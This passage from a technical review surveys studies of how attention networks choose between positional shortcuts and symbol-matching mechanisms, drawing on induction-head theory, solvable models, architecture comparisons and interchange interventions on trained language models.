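Kawata and colleagues analyse a single attention layer. Each symbol's vector has three one-hot parts (a single 1 and otherwise zeros), which record its position, its identity and the identity of the symbol before it. An induction head normally needs an earlier layer to supply the preceding symbol, but here the input already includes it. All the weights start at 0, so at first the network attends evenly to the whole string and gives every possible output the same probability.

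Training consists of two large gradient steps. The first changes the value matrix. Because the answer always occurs somewhere in the string, this step makes the network more likely to output the symbols it attends to.

The second step changes the matrix that determines the match scores. Attending more to position 5 would now make the right output more likely, so the step links the properties of the second trigger to the properties of the vector at position 5. Two of these links correspond to the two solutions:

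- The positional link goes from position 9 to position 5.
- The induction link goes from T to any symbol that comes after a T.

Both have a strength proportional to 1/9 because the network initially divided its attention equally among the nine positions. With one gap length and one trigger symbol, they are equally strong.

Now suppose that the training strings have gaps of 3 to 8, all equally common. The second trigger can be at position 9, 11, 13, 15, 17 or 19, and each position needs its own positional link. Only a sixth of the strings contribute to the link from 9 to 5. The induction link is the same for all six gap lengths, so every string contributes to it.

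Several trigger symbols have the opposite effect. Each trigger needs its own induction link, and only strings with that trigger strengthen it. All strings with the same gap length still strengthen the same positional link. The table shows the strengths of the links, leaving out a common factor.

| Gaps in training | Link from position 9 to 5 | Induction link, one trigger | Induction link, two triggers |
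|---|---|---|---|
| 3 only | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| 3 to 8 | 0.019 | 0.076 | 0.038 |

For the test string with gaps of 1 and 5, the positional link raises the match score of position 5, and the induction link raises the score of position 3. If there are two triggers and all training gaps are 3, the positional link is twice as strong as the induction link, so the network reads the wrong symbol. Training gaps that range from 3 to 8 instead make the induction link twice as strong as the positional link, and the network reads the right symbol.

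The second gradient step also creates two mixed links, one from T to position 5 and one from position 9 to any symbol after a T. In this example they add the same amount to both scores, so they don't affect the result. Kawata and colleagues trained networks on both sets of gaps, using 16 symbols, two of them triggers, and found the same reversal in the trained weights.

### The max-sum ratio

To compare the two signals for any mixture of gap lengths, Kawata and colleagues define the max-sum ratio. If q_ℓ is the share of training strings with gap length ℓ, the ratio is

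R = max(q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ (q_ℓ / ℓ)

where both the maximum and the sum run over all the gap lengths in the training set. The top of the fraction corresponds to the strongest positional link and the bottom to the induction link for a single trigger. (The exact link strengths depend on 2ℓ + 3 instead of ℓ, but this changes the ratio by at most a constant factor.)

With a single gap length, R is 1. With gaps of 3 to 8 in equal shares, it is

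(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8) = 0.333 / 1.218 ≈ 0.27

Kawata and colleagues prove that, with unlimited training data and suitable learning rates, this ratio has a lower and an upper threshold. Below the lower threshold, the trained network outputs the right symbol for every combination of gaps that fits within the maximum string length. Above the upper threshold, the network fails on at least one string. Both thresholds are on the order of 1 divided by the number of triggers, so doubling the number of triggers roughly halves the required ratio. The theorem doesn't give the exact constants or cover ratios between the two thresholds.

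A second theorem extends the result to finite training sets. If all gap lengths are equally common, the number of strings the proof requires for the second gradient step grows in proportion to the number of gap lengths.

We can think of 1/R as an effective number of gap lengths. For gaps of 3 to 8, it is about 3.7 rather than six, because short strings produce stronger links and so count for more. In the simplified comparison above, the induction link is stronger when there are fewer than 1/R triggers, and the two links are about equally strong with four triggers.

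Longer gaps make the weights more even. Six gap lengths from 8 to 13 give a ratio of 0.21, compared with 0.27 for six lengths from 3 to 8. Widening a range that starts at 1 lowers the ratio very slowly. Reaching 0.1 would take every gap length from 1 to 12,367, whereas a range that starts at 10 only has to extend to 26.

The compute needed for attention grows with the square of string length. Kawata and colleagues therefore looked for the mixture that needs the least compute while keeping the ratio at most 1 divided by the number of triggers. In this mixture, the gap lengths run from 1 to the number of triggers, and each length's share is proportional to the length. For four triggers, gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would make up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the strings. The ratio is then 0.25 and the average squared gap is 10, compared with 33 for equal shares of gaps from 3 to 8.

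This recipe is less certain than the theorem. It treats the threshold as exactly 1 divided by the number of triggers, although the theorem determines it only up to a constant. The proof also assumes gaps of at least 4, but most strings in this mixture have shorter gaps.

### Tests with one layer and with three

Kawata and colleagues first tested the theory on the single-layer network, using 8,192 training strings and ranges of gap lengths between 3 and 15. As they raised the longest gap, accuracy on strings with unequal gaps tended to rise. With more triggers, the network needed a wider range of gap lengths to succeed.

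They also recorded how often the network made two errors. In the first, it outputs the symbol halfway along the string, as the shortcut does. In the second, it outputs the symbol at the position that would be right for the shortest training gap, wherever the second trigger is. The second error comes from the mixed link between the trigger and a fixed position, which is usually strongest for the shortest gap. Both errors became less common as the range of gaps widened.

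A more realistic test used a three-layer transformer with separate query and key matrices. The symbol vectors no longer included the preceding symbol, so the network had to learn to carry that information forward. The researchers trained all the weights together on 32,768 strings with a single trigger symbol, using a standard optimiser. The shortest gap ranged from 4 to 20 and the longest from 4 to 40. Wider ranges again led to higher accuracy on unequal gaps and fewer positional errors, but the change was more gradual than in the single-layer network.

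Training stopped for the three-layer networks as soon as their accuracy on new strings with equal gaps exceeded 90%. The experiment therefore shows which solution appears first, but a network that had learned the shortcut might have changed with longer training.

All of these networks used absolute positions, and Kawata and colleagues leave relative encodings to future work. The answer in their training strings is always ℓ + 1 places before the second trigger, so a head that looks back a fixed distance could fit only one gap length. A relative encoding would therefore at least make this shortcut harder to use on data with varied gap lengths.

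### When more data favours the symbols

Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, studied the amount of data instead of its variety. They call attention "semantic" when it depends on the content of the symbols. Their model is simple enough that equations can describe its best solution when the symbol vectors are very long and the training set is correspondingly large.

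Each input has only two symbols, and each symbol is a vector of d random numbers with variance 0.25. A fixed attention layer, the teacher, produces the target by mixing the two vectors. The mixing weights are

0.7 × softmax(x q\* q\*ᵀ xᵀ / d) + 0.3 × A

Here x contains the two symbol vectors as its rows, and q\* is a random vector that the learner is not given. The first part depends on the symbols, while the second is the same for every input because A always mixes 60% of a symbol's own vector with 40% of the other one.

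The learner is also an attention layer, with a single trainable vector q that serves for both queries and keys. It adds a position vector to each symbol, consisting of 1s for the first symbol and −1s for the second. Its mixing weights are

softmax((x + p) q qᵀ (x + p)ᵀ / d)

where p contains the two position vectors. Training minimises the squared difference from the teacher's output, plus a penalty on large values in q.

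Cui and colleagues found two main solutions. In the positional solution, q overlaps with the position vectors but not with q\*. The two position vectors are opposites, so each symbol matches itself better than the other symbol, and this pattern approximates A. In the semantic solution, q overlaps with q\* but not with the position vectors, so it approximates the part of the teacher that depends on content.

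The positional solution has the lower training loss when α, the number of training examples divided by d, is below a critical value α_c, and the semantic solution does when α is above it. At α_c, the best q changes abruptly from positional to semantic. This critical value generally rises with the weight of A, set to 0.3 here, because a larger weight makes the part that depends on content harder to detect. Simulations with d = 1,000 agreed well with the equations.

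In further simulations, Cui and colleagues found a similar crossover when they gave the learner separate query and key vectors or made the two symbols statistically dependent. With either change, the learner needed more data before the semantic solution became better.

They also compared the attention layer with a purely positional model, which learns four fixed mixing weights and applies them to every input. With little data, when the attention layer's best solution was positional, the positional model had a smaller error on new inputs. The attention layer did better only once the amount of data passed a second threshold, which was never lower than α_c in their tests, so it had an advantage only when its best solution used the content of the symbols.

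These results concern the lowest training loss, which gradient descent does not necessarily reach. Cui and colleagues found the semantic solution in their main simulations by starting training at q\* itself, which a real learner would not know. They also ran 140 trials from random starting points with α = 2 and d = 100. Some trials ended in the positional solution, some in the semantic one and others in neither. With larger d, trials reached the semantic solution less often than the positional one, and a considerable number reached neither.

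A separate experiment shows how stable either kind of solution can be. A small transformer had to replace each symbol in a string with the number of times it occurs, so that A D D C becomes 1 2 2 1. Cui and colleagues trained one version whose attention could use only positions and another whose attention could use only the symbols' identities. On new strings of the training length, 15, both were right more than 99.8% of the time. (In the positional version, attention mixes the symbols in the same way for every string, and a later layer does the counting.)

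The researchers then removed the restrictions, disturbed the weights slightly and trained both versions further. The weights moved an average distance of about 0.6 in one version and 0.5 in the other, compared with about 160 in the original training, and each version kept its own method. Once a network has learned a working solution, further training on the same kind of data may do little to change it.

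### Different networks, same examples

Kharitonov and Chaabouni kept the training examples the same and compared architectures. One test was their middle-symbol task, where a network can fit training strings such as aaaabaaaa by outputting either the middle symbol or the fifth. They trained each architecture 100 times from different random starting points and counted how many runs agreed with each rule on every held-out string.

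| Network | Runs that output the middle symbol | Runs that output the fifth symbol | Description length, middle | Description length, fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | 5% | 0% | 31.0 | 61.8 |
| LSTM with attention | 30% | 0% | 26.3 | 57.2 |
| Convolutional network | 0% | 100% | 202.6 | 0.0 |
| Transformer | 69% | 0% | 4.8 | 35.0 |

The description length in the last two columns also takes account of runs that match neither rule perfectly. It is based on an imaginary sender and receiver who have identical untrained networks and the same input strings. Only the sender knows the outputs, which follow one of the two rules. The better the network predicts an output, the less information the sender has to transmit. An output to which the network assigns probability p takes −log p units of information, called nats, to send. An output with probability 0.5 therefore takes 0.69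 nats, and one that the network is certain of takes none.

The sender starts with the outputs of the four training strings and continues with the held-out strings, four at a time. After each block, both sides retrain their networks from the beginning on everything sent so far. The total cost is

L = c − Σ log p(yₜ | xₜ, everything sent before t)

where xₜ and yₜ are the inputs and outputs of block t, and c is the cost of the first block. Kharitonov and Chaabouni leave c out of their figures because it is the same for both rules. A shorter description length means that the network needs less evidence to pick up the rule. Only 5% of the LSTMs without attention followed the middle-symbol rule perfectly, but its description length was half that of the fifth-symbol rule, so these networks leaned towards it too.

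The convolutional network always followed the fixed-index rule, but this may be due to its learned position vectors rather than convolution. The transformer encoded positions with sine and cosine waves instead. The training strings had nine symbols, so the fifth position had a trained vector that the convolutional network could detect in a string of any length. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the experiment with the position encodings swapped.

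The transformer's 69% is also open to interpretation. Kharitonov and Chaabouni call the middle-symbol rule hierarchical because they regard each string as nested around its middle symbol. However, outputting the rarer symbol fits all their strings too, so these runs might have relied on symbol frequency instead of nesting.

The training settings affected how consistently the transformer followed the middle-symbol rule. It followed the rule perfectly in 5% of runs without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The share was 100% at a dropout rate of 0.2 and 69% at 0.5, the rate used in the main experiment. Using vectors of 64 numbers instead of 16 also raised the share to 100%. The convolutional network followed the fifth-symbol rule in at least 75% of runs at every dropout rate.

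Kharitonov and Chaabouni tested 136 combinations of architecture and size across their four tasks, and the preferred rule changed in only three cases. Dropout had more influence on LSTMs, which showed no clear preference in the middle-symbol task without it. Kharitonov and Chaabouni suggest that this explains why McCoy and colleagues, who used a dropout rate of 0.1, found that LSTMs preferred a rule based on word order.

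The rule a network learned also depended on the training data. In the task with a single training pair of a's and b's, none of the LSTMs with attention learned to match the length of new inputs when the pair had 10 a's, but 70% did with 20 a's and 99% did with 40. The convolutional networks and transformers nearly always memorised the output, whatever its length.

A network that takes a positional shortcut in one task can generalise well in another. In a third task, the word "thrice" before a symbol meant writing its output three times. In training, 36 of the 40 symbols appeared with "thrice" and the other four appeared only on their own. The convolutional network applied "thrice" correctly to those four in 75% of runs. The transformer ignored the word in 82% of runs and wrote the output once.

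### How data and architecture combine

In Cui and colleagues' model, more data of the same kind eventually makes the symbol-based solution better. It doesn't always help in Kawata and colleagues' task, where a network that sees only one gap length can learn the shortcut even with unlimited data, if there are enough triggers.

The teacher's output always depends partly on the symbols, so a positional solution leaves an error that more examples can help correct. But the trigger shortcut leaves no error on strings with equal gaps, so more strings with the same gap provide no evidence against it.

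The same goes for copying by index in the restricted toy training set, unless the designer adds a counterexample such as CAB.

Variety can help even without such counterexamples. Strings with gaps of 3 to 8 all agree with the trigger shortcut, but they divide its signal among six links. This protects less well than a counterexample, because the shortcut still fits the data perfectly and training could still find it if there were more triggers or the network encoded positions differently.

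Kharitonov and Chaabouni conclude that a network tends to follow the simplest rule that fits the training data, meaning the one with the shortest description length. But they calculate this length by training the network, so it measures what is simple for that network. The fifth-symbol rule was simplest for the convolutional network, and the middle-symbol rule was simplest for the transformer. Description length is therefore a sensitive way to detect a preference, but it does not explain where the preference comes from or predict it without training the network.

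Kawata and colleagues' analysis offers a partial explanation. In their network, the shortcut needs one link for every gap length and the induction head needs one for every trigger, so each becomes more complicated as its number of links grows. The max-sum ratio is a way to compare their complexity before training starts.

The number of links depends on how the network represents positions. One-hot vectors treat every position as unrelated to the others, so the network has to learn the link from position 9 to 5 separately from the link from 11 to 6. If one number in each position vector grew steadily with the index, a single operation that halved it could work for every gap length. Strings with different gaps would then all strengthen the same operation, and varying the gap length would no longer weaken the shortcut.

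This matters for the counting solution, which makes the same comparison in every cell of the prefix table. Given suitable position vectors, string pairs of different lengths would all reinforce that solution. The max-sum ratio is therefore no reason to expect that a wider range of string lengths alone would stop Libovický and Fraser's matching model from counting.

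## Evidence from trained models

Early experiments on string transduction measured little besides accuracy, which seldom distinguishes a positional shortcut from other causes of failure. A stronger experiment takes activations (a network's intermediate vectors) from one input and inserts them while the network processes another. Researchers have mostly used this method on retrieval tasks, in which a model looks up a fact stated earlier in a text.

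### Rewriting symbols with 50 random seeds

Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018), in *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, trained recurrent networks on a task they call symbol rewriting. Each of the 40 source symbols has its own set of target symbols, and the network has to replace every source symbol with three symbols from the matching set. A correct output for AB is three symbols from A's set followed by three from B's. Each source string has many correct outputs, so memorising targets helps little.

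Weber and colleagues trained the same small LSTM with attention 50 times on 100,000 strings of 5 to 10 symbols, with no symbol repeated within a string. They changed only the random seed, which affects the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They tested every network on four sets of 2,000 new strings. The table gives the percentage of valid outputs.

| Test strings | Mean of 50 runs | Lowest run | Highest run |
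|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 symbols, no repeats | 99.85 | 99.73 | 99.88 |
| 5 to 10 symbols, with repeats | 86.67 | 45.70 | 99.85 |
| 1 to 4 symbols | 64.36 | 32.80 | 96.35 |
| 11 to 15 symbols | 32.09 | 0.15 | 97.60 |

The runs perform almost identically on ordinary strings, but on long strings they range from complete failure to near-perfect accuracy. These figures may be slightly inflated, because Weber and colleagues tuned the learning rate and dropout rate on a validation set that contained repeats and lengths from 3 to 12.

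The results don't show a positional shortcut, because in this task position correctly identifies the source symbol. The symbol to read at output step t is always at input position t/3, rounded up. *Learning compositionally through attentive guidance* (2018), which reused the data, defines the correct attention target in the same way. A network that followed this formula would be right on all four test sets, and repeated symbols would not affect it. The errors on repeated symbols therefore suggest that many of the networks relied on something else.

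Networks that did well on repeats tended to do badly on long strings, with a correlation of −0.71. One run scored 99.85% on repeats and 1.40% on long strings, while another scored 45.70% and 97.60%. One would expect this if some networks moved through the source by position and others by symbol. A network that finds the next symbol by counting positions can handle repeats but may miscount beyond position 10, whereas one that works like an induction head can handle any length but may go wrong on repeats.

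That explanation is only a guess, because Weber and colleagues scored each output as valid or invalid and did not report which errors the networks made or where they attended. A network that stopped too early on long strings would get the same score as one that read the wrong symbol.

### Copying, reversing and repeating

In *Learning Transductions and Alignments with RNN Seq2seq Models*, Wang (2023) trained recurrent networks on four tasks over the 26-letter English alphabet. Identity copies the string, and reversal writes it backwards. Total reduplication writes it twice, and quadratic copying writes it as many times as it has letters, so abc becomes abcabcabc.

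Wang compared simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs (a gated design similar to the LSTM), with and without attention. In each network, an encoder read the whole source before a decoder wrote the target. Wang trained the networks on 10,000 strings of 6 to 15 letters, then tested them on new strings of the same lengths, shorter strings of 1 to 5 letters, and longer strings of 16 to 30. The table shows the percentage of outputs that the networks with attention got entirely right, averaged over three runs.

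| Task | Simple, trained lengths | Simple, other lengths | GRU, trained lengths | GRU, other lengths | LSTM, trained lengths | LSTM, other lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 99.9 | 18.8 | 100.0 | 33.8 | 100.0 | 33.9 |
| Reversal | 100.0 | 37.5 | 99.9 | 21.7 | 99.9 | 24.1 |
| Total reduplication | 99.8 | 35.0 | 99.8 | 19.2 | 99.8 | 19.2 |
| Quadratic copying | 1.5 | 1.6 | 60.3 | 5.2 | 61.0 | 6.4 |

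Attention improved copying accuracy at every length, but accuracy remained lower at lengths not used in training. An LSTM without attention copied 77.0% of strings correctly at the trained lengths and 10.0% at the others.

As with symbol rewriting, a network that read by position would follow the intended rule in all four tasks. Wang's networks failed to extend that rule to new lengths, which is different from learning the wrong rule.

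A follow-up experiment with sorting also shows that a drop in accuracy at untrained lengths is little evidence of whether a network uses position. When a network puts the letters of a string in alphabetical order, the output step no longer determines where to read. In the best runs with attention, GRUs and LSTMs sorted more than 99% of strings correctly at the trained lengths and about 31% at other lengths. The best copying runs reached 36% to 37% at other lengths. Accuracy therefore fell almost as much in copying, which a network can do using position alone, as in sorting, where position doesn't help.

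Part of the drop in accuracy on long strings comes from having more chances to make a mistake. Wang points out that if each symbol is wrong with probability ε, a string of n symbols is right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. An error rate of 1% per symbol would leave 86% of 15-letter strings correct and 74% of 30-letter strings.

In quadratic copying, simple recurrent networks with attention almost never got a whole output right, but in the best run their outputs matched an average of 85% of the target before the first mistake. They seemed to have learned to repeat the source but not when to stop. To check this, Wang scored the trained networks against a target of 40 copies, which none had been trained on. The best simple recurrent network, a larger version trained for the follow-up, matched 96% of this target before its first mistake when the source length was one used in training. No GRU or LSTM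 matched more than 27%.

That 27% is a sign of counting, because the source strings averaged 10.5 letters and a network that stopped after the right number of copies would match 10.5/40 of the longer target, or about 26%. At the other lengths, the strings averaged 18 letters, so correct counting would give 45%, but no GRU or LSTM got above 24%. The gated networks therefore appear to have tracked source length within the training range but, outside it, either lost track or made copying errors before finishing. The simple networks did not track source length at all.

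Wang lacked the resources to try many training settings and accepts that other choices might have given better results. The networks' structure also mattered. Recurrent networks with fewer than 400 parameters copied random strings of 10,000 letters perfectly. These networks wrote each letter immediately after reading it, so they never had to store a string and locate each letter in it later.

### Inserting activations from a second input

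An interchange intervention is a more direct test of what a network relies on. The researcher runs a model on two inputs and replaces part of what it computes for one input with the corresponding part from the other. If the inputs are well chosen, each possible mechanism would produce a different output.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used this method to study how language models look up paired items. In one of their examples, the original input is

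Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?

and the second input is

Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

The intervention copies the vector at the last position of the second input, at the layer just before the model retrieves its answer, into the same layer and position in the original run. The answer then depends on what that vector contains.

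| Mechanism | Content of the inserted vector | Answer in the original |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "the second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | "the pair with Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| No effect | nothing the model uses | tea |

The lexical and reflexive mechanisms both depend on a word's identity rather than its place in the list. Models need the reflexive mechanism because of the causal mask. In "Tim loves tea. Who loves tea?", the vector for "Tim" cannot encode anything about "tea" because "tea" comes later. The model therefore cannot find "Tim" by searching for a vector that contains information about "tea", and has to use a pointer to "Tim" that it stored at "tea".

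An answer of "pie" could also mean that the inserted vector contained the answer itself. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second input so that Ann loves cod, a word absent from the original. When they inserted the vector just before retrieval, the model did not answer "cod", so the vector must have held a pointer that had no target in the original input. The same insertion one layer later made the model answer "cod".

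One study tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to 20 groups, and ran two of them on all ten of its tasks. Earlier work with two or three groups had explained the models' answers by position alone. With 20 groups, this explanation held only near the ends of the list. In the middle, the models gave the positional answer in about 20% of cases. Many of their other answers came from groups close to the position indicated by the inserted vector, which suggests that the models had only approximate information about position. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) used a different method of analysis on Gemma 2 2B and also found that position explained retrieval well at the edges of the list but poorly in the middle.

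Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote down a formula for the score of each group i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref · 1{i = i_R}

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the three mechanisms select. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, with a width σ that depends on the position, and 1{…} is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The positional mechanism thus spreads its support over neighbouring groups, while the other two each support exactly one group. The weights for those two also depend on which group they select.

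When fitted to Gemma 2 2B's answers on one task, the full formula scored 0.95 for agreement with them, on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.67 without the positional term and 0.85 with a positional term that supported only a single group. A model that used only an exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability. Gemma therefore relied heavily on position to retrieve its answers, but position was unreliable and the other two mechanisms corrected for it.

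When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put up to 10,000 tokens of irrelevant sentences between the groups, the lexical mechanism had less influence and the positional mechanism had slightly more, even though the positional mechanism became less precise. In the first half of the list, hardly any positional information remained except for the first group.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) identified separate components of attention queries and keys for a group's order and for the identity of its words, and intervened on those components.

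### Images, noise and a change of mechanism

Pretrained models learn from enormous and varied text, so they can't show what a particular training set encourages. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) instead trained small transformers from scratch on a two-step retrieval task. The context lists coloured shapes, such as a red circle and a green triangle. A second list assigns an item to each shape, such as item a to the circle and item b to the triangle. The question gives only a colour, so for "red" the network has to get from red to circle and then from circle to item a.

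The number and letter tasks of Urrutia and colleagues determined which mechanism a network used. Here a network can use either mechanism. It can link red to the circle by remembering that both belong to "pair 1" in the list, or it can attach the colour to the shape and search for that colour later.

The network had 12 layers and used rotary position encoding. After training on text with up to eight objects, it was perfect on new examples of that size but only 37.2% accurate on longer lists. Buzeta and colleagues then continued training with a picture of the coloured shapes instead of a list, using a frozen image encoder to convert the picture into vectors, and finally returned to text. According to the main description, the number of objects never exceeded eight, but the appendix describes a last text stage with a capacity of "up to 32 items", which may refer to the number of different labels.

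A picture takes up many more positions than a short list, so the benefit might come only from exposure to larger position numbers. To test this, Buzeta and colleagues inserted 100 noise tokens between neighbouring pairs in the text. The network could not attend to these tokens, so they only moved the real symbols further apart. In a list of eight pairs, the last pair started at position 715 instead of 15.

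| Training | Accuracy beyond eight objects | Standard error | Mechanism found by intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% | 4.0 | Positional |
| Text with noise tokens | 57.5% | 6.8 | Mostly positional, partly symbol-based |
| Images, then text | 69.5% | 3.3 | Symbol-based |
| Images, then text with noise tokens | 83.6% | not given | Symbol-based |

The last column comes from the interchange intervention of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, applied to text with up to eight objects. The text-only network made no errors on these texts but relied almost entirely on position. The image-trained network gave the same answers by matching symbols.

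Accuracy on longer lists does not depend only on which mechanism a network uses. Noise tokens raised accuracy by 20 points in a network that stayed mostly positional, and by another 14 points in one that was already symbol-based. Experience with distant positions seems to help under either mechanism, so one cannot tell from accuracy alone where the mechanism changed.

The table's comparison between images and noise is also confounded by other differences in training. Every image run started from a network already trained with noise tokens, because Buzeta and colleagues needed that stage to make image training work. These runs also had extra practice at naming the shape for a colour, and more text training afterwards. The 69.5% is therefore the combined result of the images and this other training, and no control had the same stages without the images. If the runs are treated as independent,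 the 12-point lead over noise alone is only about 1.6 times its standard error, while the 32-point lead over the text-only network is about six times its standard error.

The evidence for a change of mechanism is more consistent. The text-only network became positional with all four random seeds, although the layer at which this appeared varied, for example layer 5 in one run and layer 11 in another. Buzeta and colleagues trained image versions from each seed with three encoders, the convolutional network ResNet-152 and the transformers ViT and DINOv3. They excluded one of the 12 runs because its training diverged. The other 11 all became symbol-based.

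Those 11 networks differed in which symbols they matched. Some carried the colour along with the shape and found the item by colour. Others first used the question's colour to retrieve the shape, then found the item by shape. The method depended on the seed and the encoder.

Buzeta and colleagues traced the steps by blocking attention between particular tokens and training simple classifiers to read information from the vectors. The text-only network matches "red" in the question to "red" in the context and copies the context word's position into the question word's vector. It does the same for "circle" in the second list. It then chooses the item whose stored position matches that of "red", and the vector for the circle never contains the colour red.

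Unlike the counting solution, this mechanism matches symbols twice and uses position only as a label that links the two matches, so it gives the right answer for any order of the pairs. It therefore survived a training stage in which Buzeta and colleagues shuffled the pairs to prevent the network from memorising positions. In principle it would also work for any number of pairs, but it fails on longer lists because the network has never learned to handle the labels for pairs beyond the eighth, much as happened with longer strings in the number task. Buzeta and colleagues call the mechanism a shortcut, but it departs from the intended rule only at unfamiliar positions.

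They suggest that images discourage this mechanism because a shape can appear anywhere in a picture, so its position does not indicate its place in a list. None of their experiments isolates that cause, which could be tested with pictures that always show the shapes in the same order from left to right.

### Qwen models with and without vision

The same study first compared released models from the Qwen family, which includes text-only models and versions with added image training. Buzeta and colleagues gave both kinds purely textual retrieval tasks. In the simpler one, a text states where many people live and the model has to name one person's city. Qwen3-VL, which has the image training, was about 98% accurate even with 400 such statements. In one overall comparison, it answered 76.0% of questions correctly, against 62.6% for the text-only Qwen3 of the same size.

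Interchange interventions on three generations gave these ratios of symbol-based to positional answers:

| Generation | Text only | With vision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 1.383 | 1.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.218 | 1.282 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.819 | 2.463 |

The ratio is higher with vision each time, but the first two differences are small and have no error estimates. The paired models may also differ in other parts of their training, so the comparison is consistent with the small-scale experiment but does not confirm the cause of its result.

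### Position encodings in 22 language models

In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) ran the same kind of intervention on 22 models from eight families. They tested 29 combinations of task and question, with 20 groups in each list and 1,000 samples per combination. Thirteen of the models use rotary encoding the same way in every layer. The other nine are hybrids that vary the encoding between layers, and some omit it from certain layers.

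In all 13 uniform models, the positional mechanism accounted for more answers than either the lexical or the reflexive one. In all nine hybrids, the lexical or the reflexive mechanism accounted for the most. Qwen 2.5 72B was the most positional, with 46.0% of its answers following position and 24.8% following the other two mechanisms together. Gemma 4 2B was the least positional, with 17.1% and 61.1%. The gap between the two groups was small, however. The lowest ratio of positional to other answers among uniform models was 0.59, and the highest among hybrids was 0.53. On some individual tasks the order was reversed.

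These ratios depend heavily on the tasks. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, Enouen and Galhotra found 1.28 positional answers for every symbol-based one, whereas Buzeta and colleagues found 1.22 symbol-based answers for every positional one. It is therefore safer to compare ratios within a study than between studies.

Released models differ in many ways besides their position encoding, so Enouen and Galhotra also examined three small models that other researchers had trained under matching conditions. The first used rotary encoding and full attention in every layer. In the second, half of the layers could attend only to the nearest 128 tokens. The third had the same restriction and no position encoding in its full-attention layers. On a task about objects in boxes, the ratio of positional to other answers was 0.30, 0.40 and 0.14, respectively. Removing the encoding from the full-attention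 layers made the model less positional, while restricting attention alone did not.

A simple classifier could predict an item's place in the list with 94.8% accuracy from the first model's vectors and 82.7% from the last model's. It could predict which object was in a box with about 99% accuracy from either model's vectors. So the last model still had a good deal of information about order, and even the first model did this task mainly by matching words.

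Relying less on position lowered accuracy on one retrieval task. Enouen and Galhotra hid four numbers in a long text, each with a four-word key, and asked for the number belonging to one key. When the keys had no words in common, the fully rotary model was right 97.0% of the time and the model without position encoding in its full-attention layers 88.2%. When all the keys shared two words, the figures fell to 84.6% and 57.4%. But on a task that asked for the values of several keys at once, the fully rotary model scored 35.0% and the other model 85.7%.

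### Near-perfect accuracy without the intended mechanism

A shortcut can also depend too much on the particular symbols. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers to continue patterns. After the example "x y y", the pair "p q" should continue with q, and after "x y x" it should continue with p. The intended rule depends on which symbols match, regardless of what the symbols are.

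In some training sets, Li and Webb restricted some symbols to the first role of a pattern and others to the second. When every symbol was restricted, a network could succeed by remembering each symbol's role, without comparing symbols. Accuracy on new examples of the same kind stayed close to 100% however many symbols were restricted.

Their intervention nonetheless showed a large change. At the last symbol of the example, they replaced the average activation for one pattern with the average for the other and counted how often the network switched to the other pattern's answer. It switched in 98% of cases when no symbols were restricted and in almost none when all of them were.

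The result also depended on training time. With 100 symbols and two patterns, the intervention changed only 5% of answers when accuracy first reached 95%. That share rose sharply after much longer training, so the networks had apparently solved the task one way and then switched to another. With ten patterns, the intervention already changed 95% of answers when accuracy first reached 95%.

Li and Webb conclude that varied data matters more than architecture, since even a plain network without attention developed the same response to the intervention. Their conclusion is compatible with the effect of position encoding that Enouen and Galhotra found, because Li and Webb altered other parts of the transformer and measured whether a network represents a pattern independently of its symbols, not whether it looks items up by their order.

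### From retrieval to strings

The retrieval experiments show that trained transformers can use position as a label even when they could match symbols instead, and that perfect accuracy on familiar inputs can hide this. Both findings matter for string transduction, but retrieval differs from it in ways that limit the comparison.

In a spelling-to-sound task, a network has to keep track of how far it has got, because the input doesn't specify the next letter to pronounce in the way a retrieval question specifies what to look for. Using position is a natural way to do this, and networks may be more inclined to do so than in retrieval, though none of the retrieval experiments measures this difference.

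The lists in these experiments also contain only distinct items, but ordinary strings repeat symbols, which can make an induction head attend to the wrong occurrence. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) studies how positional information can determine which occurrence to copy next.

Leading language models show the same weakness that Veitsman and colleagues found in Llama and Qwen. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested them on reproducing strings exactly, including strings of 0s and 1s, and on rewriting strings as Python lists. Accuracy fell as the strings became more repetitive, and the models again seemed to copy by matching symbols, as an induction head does. Matching symbols is the shortcut here, which reverses the problem in Buzeta and colleagues' experiment.

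These interventions are even further from testing the counting solution, because it doesn't look up an answer. A network that labels pairs by position in a retrieval task can represent positions, which is only one of the conditions for counting.

An interchange intervention could be adapted to strings fairly easily. Suppose a network has learned to copy strings without repeated letters, which it could do either by position or by following the symbols. In the original run, the source is kampt and the network has written kam, so the next letter is p. In the second run, the source is atkmp and the network has written a, so the next letter is t. The researcher inserts the second run's activations at the latest output letter into the original run. A network that tracks its position would then write a, the second letter of kampt. A network that looks up the letter it has just written and copies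 the one after it would write m, which follows a in kampt. If the network wrote t, the inserted activations must have already contained the next letter or a pointer to it, and if it wrote p, they had no effect.

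## Model structures that discourage counting

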